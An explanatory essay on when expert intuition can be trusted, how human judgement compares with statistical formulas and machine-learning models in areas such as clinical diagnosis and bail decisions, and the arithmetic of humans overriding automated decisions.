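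These interviews are good evidence that commanders seldom compare options, though the officers relied on memory and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest what else they could have done. They are weak evidence that the decisions were good, because Klein and colleagues studied how officers decided, not whether they were right. Chess provides a firmer test because players win or lose. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but have no such advantage when the pieces are placed at random (Larrick and Feiler, 2015, *Expertise in Decision Making*). Their advantage therefore comes from recognising patterns rather than from better memory in general, and William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 of these patterns.

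### Nurses who worry

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, who ran the study, went through particular cases with them and compiled a list of the cues they relied on. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and developed a training programme based on the list.

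In such studies, colleagues usually decide who is an expert. For instance, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) compared 14 nurses whom managers had nominated as experts with 5 less experienced ones. A good reputation is some evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how often a nurse worries about a healthy baby.

Later research has recorded nurses' worries before the outcome was known. In *The fifth vital sign*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses on four adult wards rate on a five-point scale how likely each patient was to get worse. Over 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift), the ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. There were only 169 such events, so even good ratings would bring many false alarms. Suppose nurses gave a high rating before 70 percent of the events and on 5 percent of the other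 patient-shifts. Only about 7 percent of the high ratings would then be followed by deterioration. Such ratings may still be useful, since checking on a patient takes little effort. A review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found 37 signs behind such worries, and seven of its studies reported that nurses had worried before vital signs got worse.

Clinicians did much less well in a study of sepsis in children, *Impact of parental and healthcare professional concern on the diagnosis*. The study measured the chance that a child with sepsis would cause more concern than a child without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Nurses scored 0.57 and doctors 0.63. A model using easily available observations scored about 0.75, and adding the clinicians' concern did not significantly improve it. Ward nurses may have done better because they can compare patients with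 how they looked a few hours earlier, whereas these clinicians were judging children who had just arrived.

### Experts who do no better

The best-known evidence against experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected specialists' forecasts of political and economic events and published the results in 2005. In forecasts one to five years ahead, specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates when predicting economic indicators and changes of leader or policy. Similarly, in early studies, practising clinical psychologists diagnosed patients no better than psychology students did.

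Unlike the fire commanders, these experts were compared with a rival or a formula. Kahneman and Klein point out that Klein's research tradition compares professionals with the best in their field, while Kahneman's compares them with the best possible use of the information. An experienced clinician may easily do better than a novice but worse than a simple formula.

### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed, and were surprised by how little they did. Both accepted Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. A nurse who sees that a baby is ill is doing much the same as someone who sees that a friend is tired.

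If this is right, skilled intuition requires two things. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning stable links between identifiable cues and later events or the results of possible actions. Second, people must have had the chance to learn these links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Poker players often lose good bets, but such bets make money in the long run, and players can learn to recognise them.

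People also have intuitions when these conditions are missing, because they unknowingly answer an easier question in place of a hard one, as Kahneman's theory of heuristics describes. The two traditions had therefore been studying different kinds of intuition, one that comes from experience of the task and one that comes from this substitution when people lack that experience.

### Shanteau's two lists

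The psychologist James Shanteau had reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992). He noticed that researchers who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied those who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers who admired experts had studied those in fields such as physics. He sorted occupations by how well their experts performed.

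| Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |
| astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | stockbrokers |
| chess masters, test pilots | court judges |
| accountants, insurance analysts | college admissions officers, personnel selectors |
| photo interpreters | intelligence analysts |

He then looked for features of the tasks that separated the two lists.

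| Where experts do well | Where they do badly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It changes |
| They judge objects | They judge behaviour |
| Problems are repetitive and fairly predictable | Problems are unique and less predictable |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| One can analyse the problem objectively and in parts | One can do neither |
| Experts agree about what they see | They disagree |
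| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Kahneman and Klein's conditions are among these features. The others are harder to interpret because several may be results of experts' success rather than causes of it. For example, experts may agree and have decision aids because their field has already found out which cues work. Test pilots judge things that change quickly, so what an expert judges doesn't have to be static.

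Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they do some parts of their work well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Whether to trust an expert's intuition therefore depends on the specific judgement, such as how much rain will fall tomorrow, rather than on the profession.

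### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Fast and clear feedback can still mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if it is poor, misleading or missing. His example is an early 20th-century New York physician famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. The physician felt patients' tongues before announcing the diagnosis, and was always right because he infected them himself by not washing his hands.

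The physician had plenty of practice and saw quick, unmistakable results, but the predictions were not independent of the outcomes. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) generalises this by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases where they apply what they learned. Its example is a manager who hires staff on the basis of a test.

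| Relation between the two sets of cases | Example | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The test predicts performance perfectly | Kind |
| Differ only by chance | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Some cases missing from experience | The manager never sees how rejected applicants would have done | Wicked |
| Experience includes cases that no longer occur | The best graduates have stopped applying | Wicked |
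| The decision changes the outcome | Those hired get excellent mentors | Wicked |
| Nothing in common | The manager judges by looks, which are irrelevant | Wicked |

Suppose half of 100 applicants would do well in the job, and the manager hires 20 using a worthless test. If good mentors raise the success rate of those hired to 80 percent, the manager will see 16 of the 20 succeed and conclude that the test works. More years of the same experience will strengthen the belief. The studies of worried nurses have a milder form of this problem, because a nurse's worry may lead doctors to move a patient to intensive care.

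### Why confidence is a poor guide

Skilled and unskilled intuitions both come to mind automatically, usually as a single answer, and people don't see which memories produced them. Kahneman and Klein therefore conclude that nothing in the experience distinguishes correct intuitions from incorrect ones. People seem to be bad at recognizing patterns in their own minds, so an expert who can notice that a fire is behaving oddly may still not notice that their own hunch has no basis.

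Confidence depends largely on how well the information fits together, not on how good it is. If three colleagues praise a job candidate, their accounts are consistent even if all three are repeating the same letter of reference. Flimsy, repetitive evidence can therefore make people very sure. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling was as strong as before. He called this the illusion of validity.

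People in laboratory studies are often overconfident, but weather forecasters are an exception. Larrick and Feiler describe a 1977 study in which it rained 90 percent of the time when forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of rain. So confidence can be informative when people have checked it against results many times. But an outsider can only tell whether a forecaster's confidence is reliable from the forecaster's record, and how sure the forecaster sounds adds very little.

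### Three jobs

To apply the two conditions, one first has to specify the exact judgement, then ask whether valid cues exist for it and what the person later learns about the outcome.

A weather forecaster predicting whether it will rain in a certain place in the next 24 hours can use air pressure, wind and the weather elsewhere. These are reliable cues, so the first condition holds. The forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, and the forecast has no effect on the rain. Someone who forecasts 200 days a year gets 2,000 clear results in ten years, so one should trust an experienced forecaster's intuition about rain. Hail is much rarer, and the same ten years may provide only a few cases, so there is less reason to trust the forecaster's intuition about hail.

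An emergency physician judges what is wrong with a patient and what to do in the next few minutes. Medicine has many valid cues, so the first condition mostly holds here too. But the physician sees only the immediate results. Later results depend on other doctors' treatment and on what the patient does, and the patients who come back are not a representative sample. A physician's intuition that someone is about to collapse deserves trust, because the physician soon learns whether it was right. Intuition about which patients can safely go home deserves less trust, unless the hospital tells the physician what happened to them.

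A stock picker judges which shares will rise more than the market. Feedback is excellent, since prices appear every day. But the first condition fails, because if public information showed that a share was too cheap, investors would already have bought it and raised the price. Some stock pickers will still look skilled by luck. If 1,000 of them each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 will do so five years in a row. Larrick and Feiler add that financial experts can estimate what a company is worth quite well. That is a different judgement, and success at it may make people overconfident about predicting prices.

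### Is validity known in advance?

This account could be circular. If we call an environment valid whenever its experts succeed and invalid whenever they fail, no evidence can disprove the account. Kahneman and Klein came close to this with Tetlock's forecasters. They wrote that Tetlock's results had not been obvious beforehand, then inferred from the experts' failure that long-term political forecasting was "simply impossible". They supported this with a thought experiment about how different the 20th century would have been if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

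In other cases, we can judge validity without looking at the experts. The argument about share prices rests on how markets work, and there are physical reasons to expect signs before a burning building collapses. Researchers can also measure predictability directly, by finding how closely the best combination of known cues correlates with the outcome. Larrick and Feiler describe this measure, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, as a limit on how well anyone can do. If the best combination of all available cues has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, nobody who relies on those cues can do better for long.

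But the limit applies only to cues that the researchers have thought of. Before Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's interviews, a list of cues based on the medical literature would have left out some that the nurses used, and made infection in newborns look less predictable than it was. Lasting success by experts therefore proves that an environment has some validity. Failure proves little, because the experts may have missed the cues, or nobody may have found them yet.

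Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) later tested the claim that long-range forecasting is impossible. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reports on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, up to 25 years ahead, which they could finally score in 2022. The forecasters had estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons and how likely borders were to change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Tetlock and colleagues also complain that reviewers had exaggerated the 2005 results, which did not show that experts were no better than chance and provided no data on forecasts beyond five years.

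The new study is small, and the researchers list weaknesses including rushed forecasters and a crude definition of expertise. The results also depend on how history turned out. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, the specialists' advantage grew, and when they assumed a nuclear war, it vanished. Still, the study is good reason not to call all long-term political forecasting impossible. Validity varies between questions within the same field, so politics is too broad a category to call valid or invalid.

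The specialists' success also shows a limit to the second condition. Nobody gets quick feedback on a 25-year forecast, so they can't have learned the skill by practising it. They may have reasoned from what others had discovered about how countries build weapons. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition that comes from a person's own experience, so an expert who doesn't meet them may still have useful knowledge.

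Some people seem to meet both conditions and still lack skill. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn but let a player's appearance influence them too much and overlooked important variables. Useful cues existed, because statistical analysis later found them. Kahneman and Klein do say that skill will develop only in people "of sufficient talent", but that makes the theory harder to test, since any failure can be blamed on a lack of talent. It is safer to read the two conditions as necessary but not sufficient, which makes them more useful for deciding when to distrust an intuition than for guaranteeing a good one.

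### Can practice and feedback be improved?

Experience alone is often not enough to make an expert's intuition reliable. People who reach the top in chess, music or medicine have typically practised for about 10,000 hours, though some chess grandmasters needed only 3,000. The 10,000-hour figure comes from people who succeeded, so it doesn't show what the same practice would do for anyone else. People who keep repeating easy cases stop improving. *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that many accounting tasks don't naturally provide the experience that expertise requires.

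One remedy is to create a kind environment artificially. After Hogarth and Emre Soyer let people watch the outcomes of a random process one after another on a computer, the participants gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Flight simulators similarly let pilots practise handling rare emergencies. In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues combined Klein's interview method with a survey of experts to design simulations that teach nursing students to recognise sepsis.

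However, making experts spell out their cues can do harm. In a study Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the visible signs, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better if they read the list first. Experienced doctors did worse with the list, perhaps because it drew their attention to irrelevant signs they would normally have ignored.

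Recent work tries to use nurses' intuition without asking them to explain it. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that hospital warning systems often include worry as a reason to call for help, although its meaning isn't always clear. Nurses may still struggle to justify a concern when the vital signs look normal, so the CONCERN project looks for signs of concern in how they use the hospital's record system. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) combined these signs with ordinary clinical data to predict which patients would get worse. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (2026) suggests that other bedside observations may be better than changes in vital signs at showing who needs urgent care.

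Forecasters of distant events have fewer ways to improve their feedback. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that vague wording can make it impossible to judge whether a forecast was right, and that this problem is often worse for long-range forecasts. But some of the skill is logical, and people can learn it without waiting for results. If the chance of an event is f each year, and the years are independent, then

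chance of at least one event in T years = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If the chance is 1 percent a year, the formula gives 63.4 percent over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts. Adding the yearly chances gives 100 percent, and averaging them gives 1 percent. A forecaster who knows the formula avoids both errors, but the accuracy of the answer still depends on the yearly figure.

When experts can't check their judgements against results, discussion is a poor substitute. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on shorter-range questions, to estimate threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from artificial intelligence. The two groups debated for four months, with rewards for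 sharing their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much. The superforecasters earned their records on questions whose answers are now known, so those records are only indirect evidence of how well they judge threats to humanity's survival.

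## How does human judgement compare with formulas and machine-learning models?

Many professional predictions prove right or wrong within a few years, so researchers can give the same cases separately to an expert and a formula and see which predicts better. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this comparison famous in 1954, and formulas have done so well that much of the later research has been about why.

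### Clinicians against formulas

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest comparison of human judgement with a formula that they knew of, from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable, a method much like tallying. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

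In a 1941 study, Wittman compared a rating scale with psychiatrists' predictions of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale combined 30 ratings, with weights based on a reading of earlier studies rather than a calculation. Across 343 patients, the scale predicted the correct one of five outcomes about 81 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent for the psychiatrists. The comparison probably favored the psychiatrists, since hospital staff also judged how well the treatment had worked.

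Meehl's book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about 20 studies of this kind. Meehl scored only one of them for the clinicians, and a critic later showed that it contained a statistical mistake and was really a tie. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published an analysis of 136 studies about health and human behaviour. Kahneman and Klein give the count:

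| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula more accurate | 63 |
| About equal | 65 |
| Clinicians more accurate | 8 |

A study counted as a win only if the difference in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate.

Grove and Meehl count ties in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. That is a sensible way to choose a method, but the clinicians were at least as accurate as the formula in just over half of the studies. However, they always had all the information the formula used, and in most studies they had more. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' college grades using an interview and a thick file on each student. A formula with two variables, an aptitude score and the high-school record, did about as well for women and better for men. Another analysis, *The Meta-Analysis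 of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and again found the statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

Kahneman and Klein do not think these results show that the clinicians were incompetent. The formulas were often wrong too, because most of these tasks offer only weak cues. None of the studies showed clinicians overlooking a highly valid cue that a formula used. People usually find strong cues if they get enough practice and quick feedback, but formulas are better than people at finding weak cues and using them consistently.

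### The lens model

Psychologists have put numbers on these two advantages with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. It treats both the outcome and the judge's answer as depending on the same cues. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to the outcomes and another to the judge's answers, and then calculate three correlations:

- Predictability is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that fits them best.
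- Consistency is the correlation between the judge's answers and the weighted sum that imitates them best.
- Matching is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and shows whether the judge gives the cues the right weights.

The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between answers and outcomes, is then roughly

accuracy = matching × predictability × consistency

A judge with a matching of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.8, working on a task with a predictability of 0.8, has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58. A weighted sum that imitates the judge has the same faulty weights but applies them identically every time, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A formula with the best possible weights would reach 0.80. In this example, the judge loses more accuracy through inconsistency than through wrong weights.

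Bootstrapping replaces a judge with a model of that judge. It works even though the model learns only from the judge and uses no data on outcomes. When a tired or distracted judge gives a different answer to the same case, the difference has nothing to do with the outcome, so removing it can only improve accuracy.

The model also loses something. The full equation, with C for the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained, is

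accuracy = matching × predictability × consistency + C × √(1 − predictability²) × √(1 − consistency²)

C is positive if the judge makes good use of facts outside the list of cues, or of combinations of cues that a weighted sum can't represent. In the example, the second part equals 0.36 × C. The model's gain from perfect consistency is 0.144, so the judge beats the model only if C is above 0.4.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The match between people's weights and the right weights, the predictability of the outcomes and the consistency of the judgements all averaged about 0.8. C, the correlation between the parts of the judgements and outcomes that linear models miss, averaged 0.05. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, while that of linear models of their judgements averaged 0.64.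 Experts were more consistent than novices once the researchers allowed for differences between the tasks, but they did not match the right weights any better.

### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

The best-known test of bootstrapping is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate how psychotic 861 patients seemed, based only on each patient's 11 scores from a personality test. A hospital or clinic had diagnosed each patient as either psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a model of each psychologist and compared the models' accuracy with the psychologists'.

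| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two | 0.44 |

The model was more accurate than its own psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons, so the result was not just overfitting. But the gain was small, and the lens model shows why. The typical psychologist had a matching of 0.68 and a consistency of 0.77, and the predictability was only 0.46. With such weak cues, perfect consistency adds only 0.07 to accuracy, and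 the model loses more than half of that because it leaves out what C contributes.

Goldberg meant the method for situations in which outcome data is scarce. For instance, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre seldom learns which callers later killed themselves, so there isn't enough data for an ordinary formula. A model of the psychologist doesn't need outcome data, but it will copy any misconception the psychologist holds. Goldberg's formula, which did not imitate anyone, was much more accurate than the typical model.

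### Noise

Goldberg's psychologists also disagreed with one another. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein later wrote a book about such differences, which they call noise. Sibony defines noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments" in the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. This scatter corresponds to the variance term in the earlier formula for prediction error, not to the term labelled noise.

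If a company's analysts forecast sales 2 points too high on average, and their forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average squared error is 2² for the bias plus 2² for the noise, or 8. Removing either one would halve the error.

To measure noise, an organisation can give the same case to many people who work independently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit in their book *Noise*. In an audit at an investment firm, any two analysts' valuations differed by 44 percent on average. *Noise* also reports a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years on average.

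Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three sources of noise in judgement. Some judges are harsher than others in general (level noise). The same person may decide differently on another day (occasion noise), as when a radiologist in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reads the same mammogram in two ways. People also differ in which cases they treat more severely (pattern noise), and this is often the largest source.

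These distinctions help explain Goldberg's results. A model of one psychologist removes that person's occasion noise but keeps their personal pattern. Averaging the ratings of 29 psychologists cancels much of both the occasion noise and the personal patterns, and the average was more accurate than the typical model. Level noise did not affect the results, because everyone had to spread their ratings over the scale in the same proportions. A model of the average was slightly less accurate than the average itself, presumably because there was little noise left to remove.

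A formula has no noise, since the same input always gives the same answer. But it can be biased, for example if it is based on biased human decisions, and it will then repeat the same mistake in every case.

### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Machine learning extended the comparison to decisions with serious consequences, such as US judges' decisions about whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research that compares these decisions with predictions by algorithms, including an influential 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues.

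Judges and models are difficult to compare fairly because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, since outcomes exist only for the people whom judges released. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, and a judge releases 60, of whom 12 fail to appear. At the same rate, 8 of the other 40 would also have failed to appear. But if the judge jailed those 40 because of how they behaved in the courtroom, the true number might be 20. Assuming 8 would then make a model that recommends releasing all 100 look much safer than it is.

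Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing judges to whom the courts had assigned cases at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and a lenient judge releases 80. The two groups of 100 are alike on average, and the records show what the 80 defendants released by the lenient judge did. Researchers can let the model choose 20 of these 80 to jail, and compare the remaining 60 with the 60 whom the strict judge released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions about what they would have done if released.

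They also chose bail because the law required these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested. Sentencing has other aims too, such as retribution and deterrence, so a judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence has not necessarily made a wrong prediction.

The judges released defendants with a 75 percent risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. In simulations, using the model to decide whom to jail reduced crime (mostly failures to appear) by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people accused of serious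 ones as dangerous.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. Goldberg's effect therefore appears in real decisions as well as in ratings of test profiles. The size of the possible improvement is less certain, because it comes from simulations and "up to" refers to the most favourable case.

### Later comparisons

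Later research has been more mixed. In 2024, Ashesh Rambachan analysed the same bail data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Results improved when a model's decisions replaced the judges' only where those mistakes occurred. Whether replacing the judges in every case also improved results depended on how one weighs jailing people against crime.

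In a 2025 study, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges' decisions about whether to require cash bail with the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithmic score that many American courts use. They found that the score alone misclassified more defendants than judges did when deciding without it, and that it was unnecessarily harsh.

Kleinberg's model combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, while the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors. But the difference in their results can't simply be credited to machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistics, possibly because the data usually contain only a few facts about each person. Most courts that use such tools still rely on the older kind, so these studies are better evidence about simple scores than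 about the best current models.

Even good tools predict crime poorly. In a review of six pretrial tools, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. When cues are this weak, both judges and algorithms are likely to make many mistakes.

Laboratory studies have also compared algorithms with members of the public who read short descriptions of defendants. In a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, people did relatively well against COMPAS, a commercial risk score. But they learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges seldom do, and people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. The descriptions also contained only relevant facts, whereas a judge must pick these out from police reports, speeches and the defendant's manner. People would therefore probably do worse in a courtroom than in these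 studies.

In medicine, the study of sepsis in children also directly compared a model with the concern of doctors or nurses, and the model predicted better. Sibony and Sunstein write that algorithms already read some types of X-ray better than people do. Machine learning is promising for images because each image contains thousands of measurements, which can form patterns that a simple weighted sum would miss.

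Tetlock's specialists also struggled against simple extrapolation in long-range forecasting, though low predictability can limit formulas there as much as people.

### What a formula leaves out

Meehl himself described the clearest case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, but anyone can see that its prediction is now worthless. There may be many different kinds of rare facts like this, so together they could affect a fair number of cases.

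Grove and Meehl doubt that clinicians gain much in practice from overriding a formula for exceptional cases. A clinician and a formula are equally accurate when they make the same yes-or-no prediction, so clinicians would be more accurate overall if they were right in most of the cases where the two disagree. In the 136 studies, clinicians usually were not more accurate. A broken leg is also unusually good evidence, because the cast is plain to see and the effect of the injury is certain. A clinician who thinks that a patient is an exception may be wrong about the relevant fact, its effect, or both.

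But Grove and Meehl also point out a weakness in this argument. Clinicians may disagree with a formula because they know a special fact about the case, or merely because they were inconsistent that day.

| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | Clinician right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare, decisive fact | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Inconsistency | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 11 |

The formula gets more answers right overall, although the clinician is usually right about the special facts. Using the clinician's judgement in those five cases and the formula in the rest would give 14 correct answers, more than either gives alone. Grove and Meehl therefore advise clinicians to depart from a formula only for very clear reasons. They knew of no study that had tested how often such departures succeed.

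Later research shows that some people use valuable information that a formula lacks. In Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis, C, which measures the use of such information, averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. In a 2025 study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, a minority of the 62 bail judges did better than the algorithm whose advice they could see and override. These judges were less likely to release defendants when the case report mentioned aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an address in another state, which was not a particularly good sign of risk.

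A formula can also predict the wrong thing. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data record who was arrested. Suppose 30 percent of released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, and the police catch half of the reoffenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates are then 15 and 7.5 percent. A model that predicts these figures perfectly will rate people in the first district as twice as dangerous, even though they reoffend at the same rate. Failure to appear in court is a better target because the court records it directly, regardless of how many police officers a district has.

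Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building and using an algorithm, which cover several of the same problems. They recommend algorithms for personal loans, and comparing loan decisions with the fire officer's decision to leave the burning house shows what the conditions require.

| Condition | Personal loans | Leaving a burning house |
|---|---|---|
| One can be confident that the list of variables is adequate | Mostly, since lenders have records of income and debts | No, since cues such as an odd quiet are hard to record |
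| The outcome is measurable and reliable | Yes, the borrower repays or doesn't | Partly, since officers may never learn whether a house they left was safe |
| There are many similar cases | Yes | Few |
| The benefit justifies the cost | Yes, because lenders make so many decisions | Doubtful |
| Conditions are unlikely to change and make the algorithm obsolete | Usually, but a recession could change who repays | Partly, since building materials change |

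Even loans don't meet the conditions perfectly, because lenders find out only whether the people they accepted repay (the selective-labels problem again). Kahneman and Klein still call the change to algorithms in lending an unequivocal improvement, because decisions have become faster, cheaper and less affected by race and gender.

Changing conditions are a problem for people as well. Grove and Meehl note that clinicians' habits come from particular patients and teachers, and may not suit a new clinic any better than a formula developed elsewhere. They suggest recording the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases, which a clerk could do. Clinicians could keep the same record of their own predictions, but few do.

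Kahneman and Klein also agree that people should continue to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement. The supervisor's task is to monitor the algorithm's performance and notice relevant changes in the environment, not to judge each case again.

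## Can people tell when an automated decision is wrong?

The human supervisor Kahneman and Klein describe monitors how well an algorithm performs overall. Many hospitals, courts and schools go further by having a person review each output and override the wrong ones. This works only if the reviewer can tell which outputs are wrong, which is difficult when the algorithm is more accurate than the reviewer.

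### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a machine is right in 90 percent of yes-or-no cases and a person in 80 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives these figures for an imaginary hospital and asks how often its doctors could tell right outputs from wrong ones. In 100 cases one would expect:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 72 | 18 |
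| Machine wrong | 8 | 2 |

The person and the machine disagree in 26 cases, and the person is right in 8 of them, or 31 percent. Someone who overrides the machine at every disagreement gains 8 right answers and loses 18, so accuracy falls from the machine's 90 percent to the person's own 80 percent.

Changing the assumption of independence doesn't rescue the person. If the two never made a mistake on the same case, they would disagree in 30 cases and the person would be right in 10. If the person also got all of the machine's 10 wrong cases wrong, the person would never be right in a disagreement. As machines improve, the odds get worse for a person who stays at 80 percent:

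| Machine's accuracy | Person right when the two disagree |
|---|---|
| 70% | 63% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 4% |

Overriding the machine can still help if there is a further sign of which cases it gets wrong. When the machine is 90 percent accurate, the person is right in 8 of every 26 disagreements and the machine is right in the other 18. To justify overriding, the sign must therefore be more than 2.25 times as common when the person is right as when the machine is right. A plain fact that the machine lacks, like Meehl's broken leg, would easily meet this condition.

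A person's own confidence might also help them decide when to override a machine. Suppose someone feels sure in half of all cases and gets 95 percent of those right, but only 65 percent of the others. If the machine gets 90 percent of those other cases right, the person can reach 92.5 percent accuracy overall by overriding it only when sure. But this works only if the person's confidence is a reliable guide to their accuracy, and people often feel sure for bad reasons.

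In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, quotes her in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Experiments with older AI systems fit her argument. According to In-Mind, research including a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tended to lower accuracy on tasks where the AI was better than they were.

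### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates two reasons why a reviewer may miss a wrong output. The reviewer may be unable to tell it from a right one, or may be reluctant to override anything. Both can be calculated from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Then

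sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

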